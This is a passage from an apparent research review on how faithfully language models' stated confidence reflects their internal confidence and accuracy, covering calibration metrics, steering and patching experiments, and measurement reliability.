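Kim and Kang also filled in the answer after "Guess:" themselves and had the model generate only the probability. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, confidence was 11.4 points higher for the main form than for the first alternative. Xia and colleagues found that confidence was almost perfectly stable between equivalent answers, but they used answers that the models had produced, whereas the models seldom wrote the alternative forms that Kim and Kang tested.

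Across all datasets, the models gave a right answer only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same number. When the team used the alternative forms on TriviaQA, the wrong answers scored 1.9 points higher than the right ones. The models did react to obvious mismatches, giving an average of 18% to answers taken from unrelated questions.

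On questions a model had answered wrongly, it rated its own wrong answer 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, and about as high as the right one. The prompt didn't say where any of the answers came from. This pattern is bad for reliability, but Kim and Kang suggest that it may reflect agreement with the model's own belief. If so, a faithful report should show it.

Their checklist for comparing verbalised and token confidence is based on these experiments. The table lists the checklist items whose effect on the ECE gap they measured.

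| What to report | Average change in the ECE gap |
|---|---|
| The full text before the answer, and where the answer starts | 0.287 |
| Whether the token score is for the model's own answer or the reference answer | 0.054 in the bare context, 0.224 in the guess slot |
| The rule for marking answers correct | 0.181 in the bare context, 0.005 in the guess slot |
| How token probabilities are combined | 0.054 to 0.060 |
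| The method of estimating ECE | At most 0.027 |

The checklist also includes the prompt and settings that produced the answer, a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE, and confidence intervals for the gap. If the model rates an answer that someone supplied, the study should give the answer's source and exact wording.

### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

Tian and colleagues (2023) concluded that verbalised confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's probabilities. Ni, Bi and colleagues found in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) that token probabilities were the better guide. Both studies included versions of GPT-3.5, so the choice of models doesn't explain the contradiction.

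The studies compared verbalised confidence with different signals. Token probabilities weren't available for most of the models that Tian and colleagues tested, so their "label probability" is the share of ten samples that gave the same answer, a measure of sampling agreement. Ni and colleagues used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, calculated under a prompt that told the model to answer in a few words and add "certain" or "uncertain". Their setup resembles Kim and Kang's guess slot, where token scores separated right answers from wrong ones best.

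The scoring differed too. Ni and colleagues counted how often "certain" went with a right answer and "uncertain" with a wrong one. They converted the token score into the same two categories using the cutoff that best matched the answer key on a fifth of the questions. They did not adjust the model's own words in this way. On Natural Questions, the words matched correctness for 45.1% of Llama 2's answers and the token score for 72.5%. But Llama 2 was right only 29.6% of the time, so marking every answer "uncertain" would have scored 70.4%. ChatGPT's token score beat that baseline by more, 67.4% to 57.7%, while its words scored 52.5%.

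The advantage Tian and colleagues found for verbalised confidence was mostly in calibration. They also measured how accuracy changes when only the most confident answers are kept, which depends on how well confidence ranks the answers. On trivia, ChatGPT scored 0.869 with sampling agreement and 0.879 with verbalised confidence, and GPT-4 scored 0.950 and 0.937. On TruthfulQA, where sampling agreement is a poor guide because a model can repeat the same misconception across samples, verbalised confidence was clearly ahead, at 0.622 against 0.462 for GPT-4.

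So stated numbers can be closer to accuracy than the share of matching samples, and a token score with a fitted cutoff can still classify answers better than the word "certain". Nobody has rerun the two studies under one protocol, so how much each difference between them contributed is unknown. Methods still vary in the prompt they use to measure the internal signal. Of the 15 methods in Kim and Kang's review of published comparisons, 11 came with a full account of the context. Six of these took the model's probabilities or samples from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five from one that did.

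Ni and colleagues also measured faithfulness more directly, by correlating the models' verbalised confidence with their token probabilities. On Natural Questions the rank correlations were between 0.22 and 0.37. They were weak partly because a report with only two values can't follow a continuous score closely. When the team averaged both signals over ten groups of answers, the correlations rose to between 0.75 and 0.95. The models' words broadly followed their token probabilities across groups of answers, but were a poor guide to the probability of any single answer.

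### One chain of reasoning, three verdicts

Reasoning models add a further difficulty, because a long solution has many steps and a second attempt may not contain the same ones. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* therefore resamples from a fixed prefix. For each step it examines, it keeps the question and all earlier steps, generates ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and has a small model judge whether each is consistent with the original step. The share judged consistent is the sampling confidence. To limit computation, it examines at most 20 steps per solution.

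When the prefix is fixed, the measure gives the confidence in each step conditional on the steps before it. If a model writes that Monroe was the third president, it may then give his birthplace as Virginia in all ten continuations. The second step would have a confidence of 100%, however doubtful the first was. A high average can therefore mean that the reasoning is easy to continue and have little bearing on the final answer.

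The study compares this measure with two others. DeepConf uses the five most probable tokens at each position and assigns higher confidence when probability is concentrated on the first. Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) uses hidden states to select and weight the probabilities of the generated tokens, then carries over some confidence from earlier steps. The paper calls RCC a representation-based probe, but it is not trained to predict anything and, like DeepConf, relies mainly on token probabilities.

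In one example, the reasoning model QwQ-32B correctly answers a legal question about whether a sentence overrules an earlier holding. Its reasoning includes open doubts, and its average decisiveness is 0.565.

| Estimator | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| RCC | 0.726 | 0.747 |
| Sampling from a fixed prefix | 0.880 | 0.615 |

The choice of internal signal can also change which of two models appears more faithful. The cMFG* score averages faithfulness over the range of confidence a model shows. Averaged over five datasets, DeepSeek-R1-8B had a higher cMFG* score than QwQ-32B when the signal was DeepConf (0.784 against 0.759) or RCC (0.771 against 0.734), but a slightly lower score when it was sampling (0.660 against 0.674).

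Some of the disagreement comes from scale. DeepConf's raw score has no upper limit, so the researchers divide it by 8, a value they chose after looking at early results, and cap it at 1. A raw score of 5.4 becomes 0.68. Dividing by 10 would have given 0.54 and changed the measured faithfulness of the same model. Rank correlations don't depend on such choices, but they still differ widely between signals. Across whole solutions, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.631 with DeepConf but only 0.104 with sampling confidence.

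In another example, a wrong answer had a higher sampling confidence than a right one because its shorter reasoning was easier to reproduce. A story describes a logbook that someone has moved from an aircraft's passenger cabin, where it belongs, to the cockpit, and the question is where a character would look for it. QwQ-32B wrongly chose the cockpit in three steps, with a sampling confidence of 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B reached the right answer in 147 steps, with a sampling confidence of 0.535.

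### Several references, or one chosen for the purpose?

The study of reasoning models recommends evaluating faithfulness against several estimators. This shows which conclusions depend on the choice of estimator, such as the ranking of DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, but not which conclusion is right. Siding with the majority would be a mistake, because two of the three estimators use token probabilities. Averaging the scores would be worse, because a low average could reflect either an unfaithful report or one badly scaled estimator.

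Kim and Kang instead recommend choosing the context for the token score based on how the score will be used. A system that decides whether to give its own answer should use the probabilities under the prompt that produced the answer. A system that checks answers from elsewhere needs a cutoff fitted to answers from the same source. Cutoffs don't transfer well. When Kim and Kang corrected token scores in one context with an adjustment fitted in another, the Brier score got worse in all 20 settings.

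The same principle can guide the choice between kinds of signal. If users take "90% sure" to mean that the model would give the same answer again, sampling agreement is the natural signal to compare it with. If they take it to mean that the model would still accept the answer on review, P(True) is a closer match. Someone who suspects that a model represents doubts it doesn't express needs to examine its hidden states and run causal tests of whether those states affect the report.

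Choosing the reference signal by intended use has two dangers. An evaluator who picks the signal after seeing the results can make almost any model look faithful. And if the evaluator chooses a signal because it best predicts correct answers, the faithfulness score becomes an indirect measure of reliability. The evaluator can avoid both problems by naming the reference and the reason for choosing it in advance, then reporting results for the other signals to check whether the conclusion still holds. This check is weak for many closed models, because the only available references all come from asking the model again.

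## Is the report produced from internal confidence?

A report can agree with an internal measure even if neither affects the other. Suppose a model has learned to state lower confidence whenever a question contains a rare name. Its answers to such questions would probably also vary more across samples, so its stated confidence would correlate with how often its sampled answers agree. But the rare name would explain both. If someone raised the model's internal confidence in an answer without changing the question, its stated confidence would stay the same.

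Such a report is correlationally faithful. A causally faithful report changes when internal confidence changes, even if the question and answer stay the same. The difference matters on unusual questions, because the model in the example would state low confidence about an obscure person whom it always identifies correctly.

### Reading hidden states and changing them

A model computes a hidden state for every token in every layer. If a probe can predict stated confidence from these states, they contain information about it, but the model might not use that information to produce its report. To test whether it does, researchers change hidden states while the model runs and check whether its stated confidence changes.

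In steering, researchers average the hidden states that go with high ratings, subtract the average for low ratings, and add the difference to the hidden state for a new question. In patching, they damage the input, for example by blanking out the answer, and then restore one hidden state from an undamaged run. If the original rating returns, that hidden state carried enough information to produce it. In ablation, they replace a hidden state with an average over many questions to test whether the report depends on that state. In swapping, they replace a hidden state from one question with a hidden state from another.

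Steering might raise a model's stated confidence only because the added numbers make high figures or the word "yes" more likely. *The Value Axis* (2026) checked for this using 400 partial solutions to problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The researchers asked the model Qwen3 whether each answer would probably be correct. Steering towards confidence produced more "yes" replies to this question but fewer when they inverted it, so the steering wasn't just making "yes" more likely.

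### A rating prepared before anyone asks for it

A model could work out its confidence when asked for it, or earlier. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities using short trivia questions, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Their prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes. Language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow it.

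Steering at the line break nevertheless moved the ratings up and down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon, just before the rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect. The team built its steering vectors only from questions the model had answered correctly, so the vectors captured differences in rating rather than correctness.

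In the patching experiment, the team replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the hidden state at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none of it (−1.4%).

The line break might have stored only the content of the answer, so the team also ran a swap experiment. They took 400 cases with high ratings and 400 with low ones, repeating some low-rated cases because only 221 were available. They replaced each case's line-break state with that of another question of similar length, once from a highly rated case and once from a low-rated one. The original question and answer stayed the same. Any swap brings in content from another question, so swaps between cases with similar ratings served as controls. Compared with these controls, states from low-rated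 cases lowered the ratings of confident answers, and states from highly rated cases raised the ratings of unconfident ones. The effect peaked in layer 26.

The team also traced how information from the answer reaches the rating by blocking attention, the mechanism through which one token uses information from another. When no later token could use the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When only the line break could use it, 40% changed. Stopping the final colon from using the question and answer directly had no more effect than a control. The rating therefore seems to depend on an assessment that the model forms and stores just after the answer and retrieves later, though the partial effects mean that information may also take other routes.

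That assessment contains information beyond token probability. Six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities, including the average and the minimum, together explained 10.0% of the variance in the ratings, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. But this extra information doesn't necessarily concern whether the answer is correct. The average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

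The experiments also show why probes aren't enough. Probes could read the model's confidence from several tokens where steering had no effect, including the one after the line break.

Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern as Gemma. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but ablating it made no difference. Probes found information about confidence throughout the model's written reasoning, especially at the end, so the model could have used that information to produce its rating.

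### A real assessment that is often wrong

In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed Gemma each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. The model accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

Gemma's stated confidence predicted which of its wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.737), but its token probabilities didn't (0.481). This supports the idea of an assessment separate from token probabilities. Gemma always wrote the most probable token, so a signal that only measured how strongly it favoured that token would provide no basis for rejecting it afterwards.

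A probe at the line break predicted the rejections far better, with an AUROC of 0.958. The report therefore expresses only part of the stored assessment. The probe was predicting the model's verdict, which was usually wrong on these questions, so its high score doesn't show that the model internally detects nearly all its errors.

### Does the model act on its confidence?

A model with internal confidence might use it in decisions as well as reports. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a test with 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. Models answered the questions once, then saw them again with a fifth option to abstain. On half of the questions, the researchers steered Gemma's hidden state just before the answer. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of these questions with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest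 steering towards high confidence.

A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of this effect to a shift of confidence from abstention to the real options, and 26.2% to a change in policy, meaning how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence. The larger figure shows little more than that the model answers more often when answering becomes more probable. "Confidence" here is the probability of each option's token, and a model that always picks the most probable option abstains exactly when abstention has the highest probability. The steering vector was also derived from the gap between the best option's probability and that of abstaining.

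The study's evidence about stated confidence is correlational. In all four models, including GPT-4o, confidence ratings collected earlier helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities and question difficulty. However, the ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Stated confidence and token-based confidence could both come from one internal state. In Gemma, a probe on the hidden state before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in token-based confidence. The probe predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, so the state mostly carries information about confidence rather than accuracy.

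In reasoning models, researchers can compare hidden confidence with the confidence expressed in the written reasoning. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering the hidden state at the end of a proposed answer was more reliable than editing the written confidence at changing whether the model reconsidered the answer.

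A model may still be able to use a written confidence warning that it doesn't produce itself. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), researchers inserted confidence tags such as 10% or 95% at the point where a model's reasoning had gone wrong. The four open models they tested could respond to these tags, but the confidence the models themselves stated at that point rarely reflected the error.

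### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026) report less favourable results in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. On new questions, the first probe explained 55% of the variance and the second explained 85%.

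Each probe reads the hidden state along one direction, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its likely accuracy but does not use this information in its report.

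A cosine near zero doesn't by itself prove that the two readings are unrelated. If a hidden state consisted of two numbers that always rose and fell together, a probe that used only the first and a probe that used only the second would have a cosine of zero but give matching readings on every question. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each property and found them almost as far apart as random sets. But when they defined the directions by subtracting average hidden states instead of training probes, the cosine reached +0.26, so the overlap depends on the method.

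The cosine of +0.26 came from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating. When the prompt also asked the model to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that signs of effort get mistaken for signs of confidence. Their prompts don't fit this explanation well. The combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, so the cosine changed before the model had written any reasoning.

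The team then used the accuracy probe to correct the reports. Suppose the probe predicts that a model will solve a problem 40% of the time, but the model would state 80% confidence. The program looks up the steering strength that produces an average report of 40% and applies it while the model gives its rating. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this correction reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Each corrected figure is an average of 50 reports, so a single report would be noisier.

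These gains show that steering can control stated confidence and that hidden states contain useful information about accuracy, but not that the model had made an accurate assessment and failed to express it. The probe was trained using an answer key, and the corrected report is in effect the probe's estimate in the model's words. A developer could show users that estimate directly, without steering the model.

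### Ratings that ignore the truth, or the answer

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They tested two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They collected wrong answers, replaced each with the right one, and kept the cases in which the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones then dropped sharply. They then traced this difference to the model's internal connections. In Qwen, 3,000 of 527,743 connections accounted for most of it. Removing the equivalent set of connections from each model eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

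The team then tried other replacements to test whether the Qwen circuit responds to truth. In one example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Average change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
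| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by similar amounts whatever replaced the original answer. The circuit seems to support the answer the model has chosen, largely regardless of whether it is right.

The team based this finding only on cases where the right answer lowered confidence. When they applied the same method to cases where the right answer raised confidence, they found a circuit that shared none of its ten most important components with the first. The models may therefore also have a mechanism that responds to truth, but the experiments don't show how much each mechanism contributes to an ordinary rating.

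Steering the overconfidence circuit reduced the ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. Raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered Llama's ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers hadn't changed, so the ratings had probably become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, which adjusts the stated numbers without changing the model, reached an ECE of 0.008. The steering results are therefore more useful as evidence about causes than as a way to correct ratings.

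Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) found in *ADVICE* that the confidence ratings of Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B often hardly depended on the answer. They gave the models different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities of each possible rating. For many pairs of answers, these probabilities were almost identical. Llama's ratings on trivia stayed high even when they replaced the answer with meaningless padding.

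The researchers then fine-tuned the models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, training them to rate the right one higher. Gemma's ECE on trivia fell from 0.219 to 0.062 and its AUROC rose from 0.527 to 0.774. After this training, the models' ratings fell when the researchers hid the answer.

Seo and colleagues argue that ignoring the answer is a primary cause of overconfidence. The improvement doesn't establish this, because the training also taught the models which answers deserved high ratings. An earlier method, ConfTuner, did slightly better in the same test, with an ECE of 0.057 and an AUROC of 0.827. It trains models to give ratings that match correctness, without contrasting two answers to each question.

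### Do these findings conflict?

The studies tested different models in different situations.

| | Models | When the model gives its rating | Main finding about the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Magistral Small 24B | After a complete answer | It draws on an assessment stored just after the answer |
| Miao and Ungar | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | Before solving the problem | Its direction is nearly unrelated to the direction for accuracy |
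| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B | After a complete answer | In selected errors, it favours the model's own answer whether or not it is true |
| Seo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | After a complete answer | It changes little when the answer changes |

Kumaran and colleagues and Miao and Ungar disagree less than it seems, because they study different tasks. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, the model rates an existing answer, such as "Thomas Jefferson". In Miao and Ungar's, it forecasts whether it will succeed, much as in P(IK), so its rating can't draw on an assessment stored after the answer. Model size can't fully explain the difference in results, because both studies include a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, although Miao and Ungar measured the cosines in the base version and Kumaran and colleagues found the stored assessment in the instruction-tuned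 one.

The conflict with Seo and colleagues is harder to resolve, because in both studies the model rates a finished answer. Differences between the models may explain part of it. On trivia, Gemma 3's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, while those of the older and smaller Gemma 2 were close to chance. The studies also test different things. Blocking access to the answer tests whether the rating depends on having an answer at all, while swapping one plausible answer for another tests whether the rating depends on which answer the model sees.

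Zhao and colleagues present their result as consistent with ratings that are largely independent of the answer, but in their replacement test, changing the answer had a large effect on the rating. Whether the replacement was true made almost no difference.

Much of the remaining disagreement goes away once we separate whether a self-assessment causes the report from whether that self-assessment is accurate. Suppose a model judges each of 100 answers 90% likely to be right, states 90% because of that judgment, and gets 60 right. Its reports are causally faithful but 30 percentage points too high. The swap experiment supports only the claim that a self-assessment causes the report, because the team chose donors by their stated confidence, not by whether their answers were right.

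Suppose a probe trained on an answer key predicts 60% for the same answers. The hidden states then contain the information that would correct the reports, but the model's own assessment may not use it. If so, the gap between 90% and 60% would be a failure of self-assessment rather than of reporting.

To test whether information about accuracy reaches the report, researchers could instead swap hidden states between questions that the model rates with equal confidence but answers correctly at different rates. If the ratings moved towards the donor question's accuracy, the report would be using that information. None of these studies ran that experiment.

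## Where the three dimensions diverge, and where they constrain one another

If a model is internally overconfident, its stated confidence can match its internal confidence or its accuracy, but not both. Stated confidence can also match neither and still score well on some measures.

### Four models with the same answers

Suppose four models give the same answers to 100 questions. Their internal confidence is 90% on 50 of the questions, and they get 35 of those right (70%). It is 50% on the other 50, and they get 15 of those right (30%). All four are internally overconfident by 20 points on both sets, and they differ only in the confidence they state.

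Model 1's stated confidence equals its internal confidence. Model 2's equals its actual accuracy on each kind of question, and Model 3's is always 50%. Model 4's is ten points above or below its internal confidence, depending on how the user words the request. Each wording raises half of Model 4's reports and lowers the other half.

| | Stated confidence | Average gap from internal confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
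|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Model 2 | 70% or 30% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Model 3 | 50% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Model 4 | 100% or 80%; 60% or 40% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Models 2 and 3 have the same ECE and the same faithfulness gap, but only Model 2's reports help a user decide which answers to check. Models 1 and 3 have the same Brier score for different reasons. In Murphy's decomposition, Model 1 gains 0.04 by separating the two kinds of question and loses 0.04 through overconfidence, while Model 3 does neither. Models 1, 2 and 3 are all perfectly consistent, so a user can't tell from consistency which of them is faithful or reliable. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding that their consistency measures were largely independent of the usual calibration measures.

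Some real models come close to Model 3. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares stated and internal confidence in two small models that answer questions about images. On clean images, Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence was nearly constant and detected errors with an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.92 for its internal confidence. Charts of confidence against accuracy still looked the same for both signals, because the model was usually right and confident.

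Other models behave more like Model 1. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models that don't reason at length before answering. Their stated confidence predicted whether they would later stand by an answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A hidden state just after the answer contained information about that decision before the model was offered the chance to abstain. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence expresses readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of its correctness. It could be faithful to that readiness and still predict correctness poorly.

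### How internal errors limit faithful reports

Let c be the stated confidence in an answer, s the internal confidence and t the true probability that the answer is right. In the example, t is 0.7 or 0.3, the model's accuracy on questions of that kind. For every answer,

|c − t| ≤ |c − s| + |s − t|

The same holds for averages over many answers. If the report is close to internal confidence, and internal confidence is close to the true probability, the report must be close to the true probability as well. Rearranging the inequality gives a less welcome result:

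|c − s| ≥ |s − t| − |c − t|

When stated confidence is exactly right (c = t), its distance from internal confidence equals the error in internal confidence. Model 2 therefore can't close its faithfulness gap of 0.2 by reporting differently without making its stated confidence wrong. To be both faithful and right, it would need more accurate internal confidence.

A small faithfulness gap can also move the stated confidence either towards or away from the true value. When Model 4 states 80% instead of 90%, it gets closer to the true 70%, but when it states 100%, it gets further away. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* found that faithfulness scores stayed stable in the models it examined while accuracy fluctuated, which is possible because |c − s| doesn't depend on t.

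The inequality helps to interpret some results from *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. On MMLU-Pro, the five main models stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. This overconfidence was consistent across response formats, but its source seems to differ between models. Llama-3.2-3B's ECE was 0.085 for token probabilities and 0.625 for stated confidence, so perfect faithfulness to its token probabilities would have removed most of the error. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 0.497 and 0.783, so perfect faithfulness would still have left most of the error. On the study's four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often as well calibrated as token probabilities, or better.

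That reading is only approximate, because the inequality applies to the distance from the true probability on each question, and ECE can be low even when that distance is large. Suppose internal confidence is 50% on every question, while the true probability is 80% on the easy half and 20% on the hard half. The ECE of internal confidence is then 0. If the model states 49% on the easy questions and 51% on the hard ones, its reports are only one percentage point from its internal confidence, but their ECE is 0.31. A well-calibrated internal signal and a nearly faithful report therefore don't guarantee a well-calibrated report. The internal signal also has to be accurate for different kinds of question, not just on average.

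### What changes of wording add to the Brier score

Suppose the answer stays the same but the stated confidence varies with the wording of the request. Let m be the average report over the different wordings and σ² the variance of the reports. The average squared distance from a fixed point equals the squared distance of the mean plus the variance, so the expected Brier score is

(m − t)² + σ² + t(1 − t)

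For Model 4 this is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.26. The middle term is the amount that inconsistency adds to the total, and it is zero for Model 1. The formula assumes that, for a given question and answer, variation in the reported confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses the same assumption to prove a similar result for confidence values that a model samples at random.

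Inconsistency usually worsens the Brier score less than overconfidence does. When Xia and colleagues varied the confidence request, a typical standard deviation was 8.7 points, which adds about 0.008 to the score. Overconfidence of 20 points adds 0.04. The effect of inconsistency can be much larger on single questions. The Mistral model that stated 100% confidence under five wordings and 0% under the other five had a variance of 0.25 on that question.

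Averaging reports over several wordings reduces this penalty. If the wordings' effects are independent, averaging k reports divides the variance by k. But averaging leaves m unchanged, so it could improve Model 4's score to Model 1's 0.25 at best, which is still worse than Model 2's 0.21.

Using only part of the confidence scale can also force a perfectly consistent model to lose points. The same paper on confidence priors shows that the loss is at least the squared distance between the true probability and the nearest value the model states. A model that states only 90%, 95% or 100% loses at least (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 on answers with a 60% chance of being right.

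Two models with similar Brier scores can need different remedies. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) separates the score into bias, information about the outcome, and random noise, and compares forecasting models trained with different reward formulas. The model rewarded by the Brier score improved mainly by using more information, and changes in noise contributed little. Lower noise made a comparatively large contribution to the improvement of the model rewarded by a logarithmic score.

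### Why unrepeatable reports can't correlate strongly with anything

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that random error in two measurements weakens the correlation between them. The size of the effect depends on reliability in the psychometric sense, called repeatability here. If τ² is the variance between questions in their average reports, and σ² is the variance that wording adds, then

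R = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Model 4's average reports are 90% and 50%, which have a variance of 0.04, and wording adds 0.01. Its repeatability is therefore 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. If r is the correlation that error-free measurements would show, the expected correlation between stated and internal confidence is

observed correlation = r × √(R of stated confidence × R of internal confidence)

Since r can't exceed 1, the square root sets a ceiling. With perfectly measured internal confidence, Model 4's ceiling is √0.8 = 0.89. The model reaches it because its average reports match its internal confidence exactly. If the internal measure were sampling agreement with a repeatability of 0.5, the ceiling would fall to √0.4 = 0.63. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which applies these ideas to psychological research on language models, gives the same ceiling of 0.63 for a measure with a repeatability of 0.40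 and an error-free standard of comparison.

The limit also applies to correlations with correctness. The correlation between a model's reports and whether its answers are right is 0.40 for Model 1 and 0.36 for Model 4. Their AUROCs are equal only because a ten-point change never moves a report on one kind of question past a report on the other kind.

Repeatability depends on both how much reports differ between questions and how little they change with wording. Suppose a saturated model's average reports have a standard deviation of 2 points between questions, while wording adds a standard deviation of 3 points. This model would get an excellent score of 0.97 on the robustness measure used by Xia and colleagues. But its repeatability would be only 4 / (4 + 9) = 0.31, meaning that most of the variation in its reports would be noise and that their correlation with any other measure could not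 exceed 0.55.

Li and Ni (2026) set out the assumptions behind the ceiling in *Measured or Real?*. The errors must average to zero for each question, the errors in the two measures must be independent, and no wording may shift all the reports together. If one wording raised all of Model 4's reports by ten points and the other lowered them all, the reports' correlation with internal confidence would be 1 under either wording, but the model's Brier score would be 0.30 under the first and 0.22 under the second. Errors shared between the two measures can also inflate a correlation, for example if one prompt affects both the stated number and the token probabilities read from it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language models as judges, calculates a ceiling of about 0.30 for one comparison with human ratings, but warns that this isn't a universal limit.

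Researchers sometimes rearrange the formula to estimate the correlation that error-free measurements would show, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two repeatabilities. Li and Ni tried this with two measures of how difficult images were for a classifier. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value, which is impossible. Some of the estimated repeatabilities were near or below zero, and dividing by very small numbers magnifies errors. Li and Ni recommend correcting only when both repeatabilities are clearly above zero. A correlation near zero between stated and internal confidence may therefore mean that the two are unrelated, or that the reports are too noisy to tell.

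*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) offers some evidence that noisy ratings are less useful. It tested whether models' repeated ratings of the same answers improved a separate confidence score derived from their reasoning. For Claude on MMLU-Pro, repeated ratings of a question had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and adding them raised the score's AUROC by 0.112. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the standard deviation was 12.7 points and the gain was only 0.006. The comparison covers only six combinations of model and question set. In one of the others, Gemini's ratings on medical questions had an AUROC of 0.751 on their own but raised the score's AUROC by only 0.002, which shows that informative ratings can still be redundant.

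### Correlation, distance and calibration in 30 models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these properties in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models completed eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and stated their confidence from 0 to 10. Internal confidence was measured as the probability of the chosen option relative to the other options. The team calculated how strongly stated and internal confidence correlated, how far apart they were, and how well stated confidence matched accuracy.

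Across individual questions, the correlation between stated and internal confidence averaged only 0.135. Averaging each measure within every combination of task, model and prompt raised the correlation to 0.483. Much of this apparent agreement arose because instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, tended to have higher stated and internal confidence than base models. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between the averages was −0.005.

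| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated and internal confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The instruction-tuned models were slightly more faithful when measured by correlation, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were less faithful when measured by distance, and clearly worse calibrated.

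The prompts may explain part of the difference in calibration. The base models' prompts included two worked examples with stated confidences between 4 and 6, while the instruction-tuned models' prompts included only a format example with a score of 2. In the team's tests, very high example scores raised the models' reported confidence. The moderate scores in the worked examples could have kept the base models' reported confidence low, which would reduce their ECE on hard tasks.

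A regression over 363 combinations of task, model and prompt showed how much the spread of the stated confidences mattered. An increase of one standard deviation in this spread went with an increase of 0.19 standard deviations in correlation, but also an increase of 0.78 in distance. A short calculation helps to explain why the two measures disagree. If σc and σs are the standard deviations of stated and internal confidence, and r is their correlation, the average squared distance between them is

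(difference in means)² + σc² + σs² − 2rσcσs

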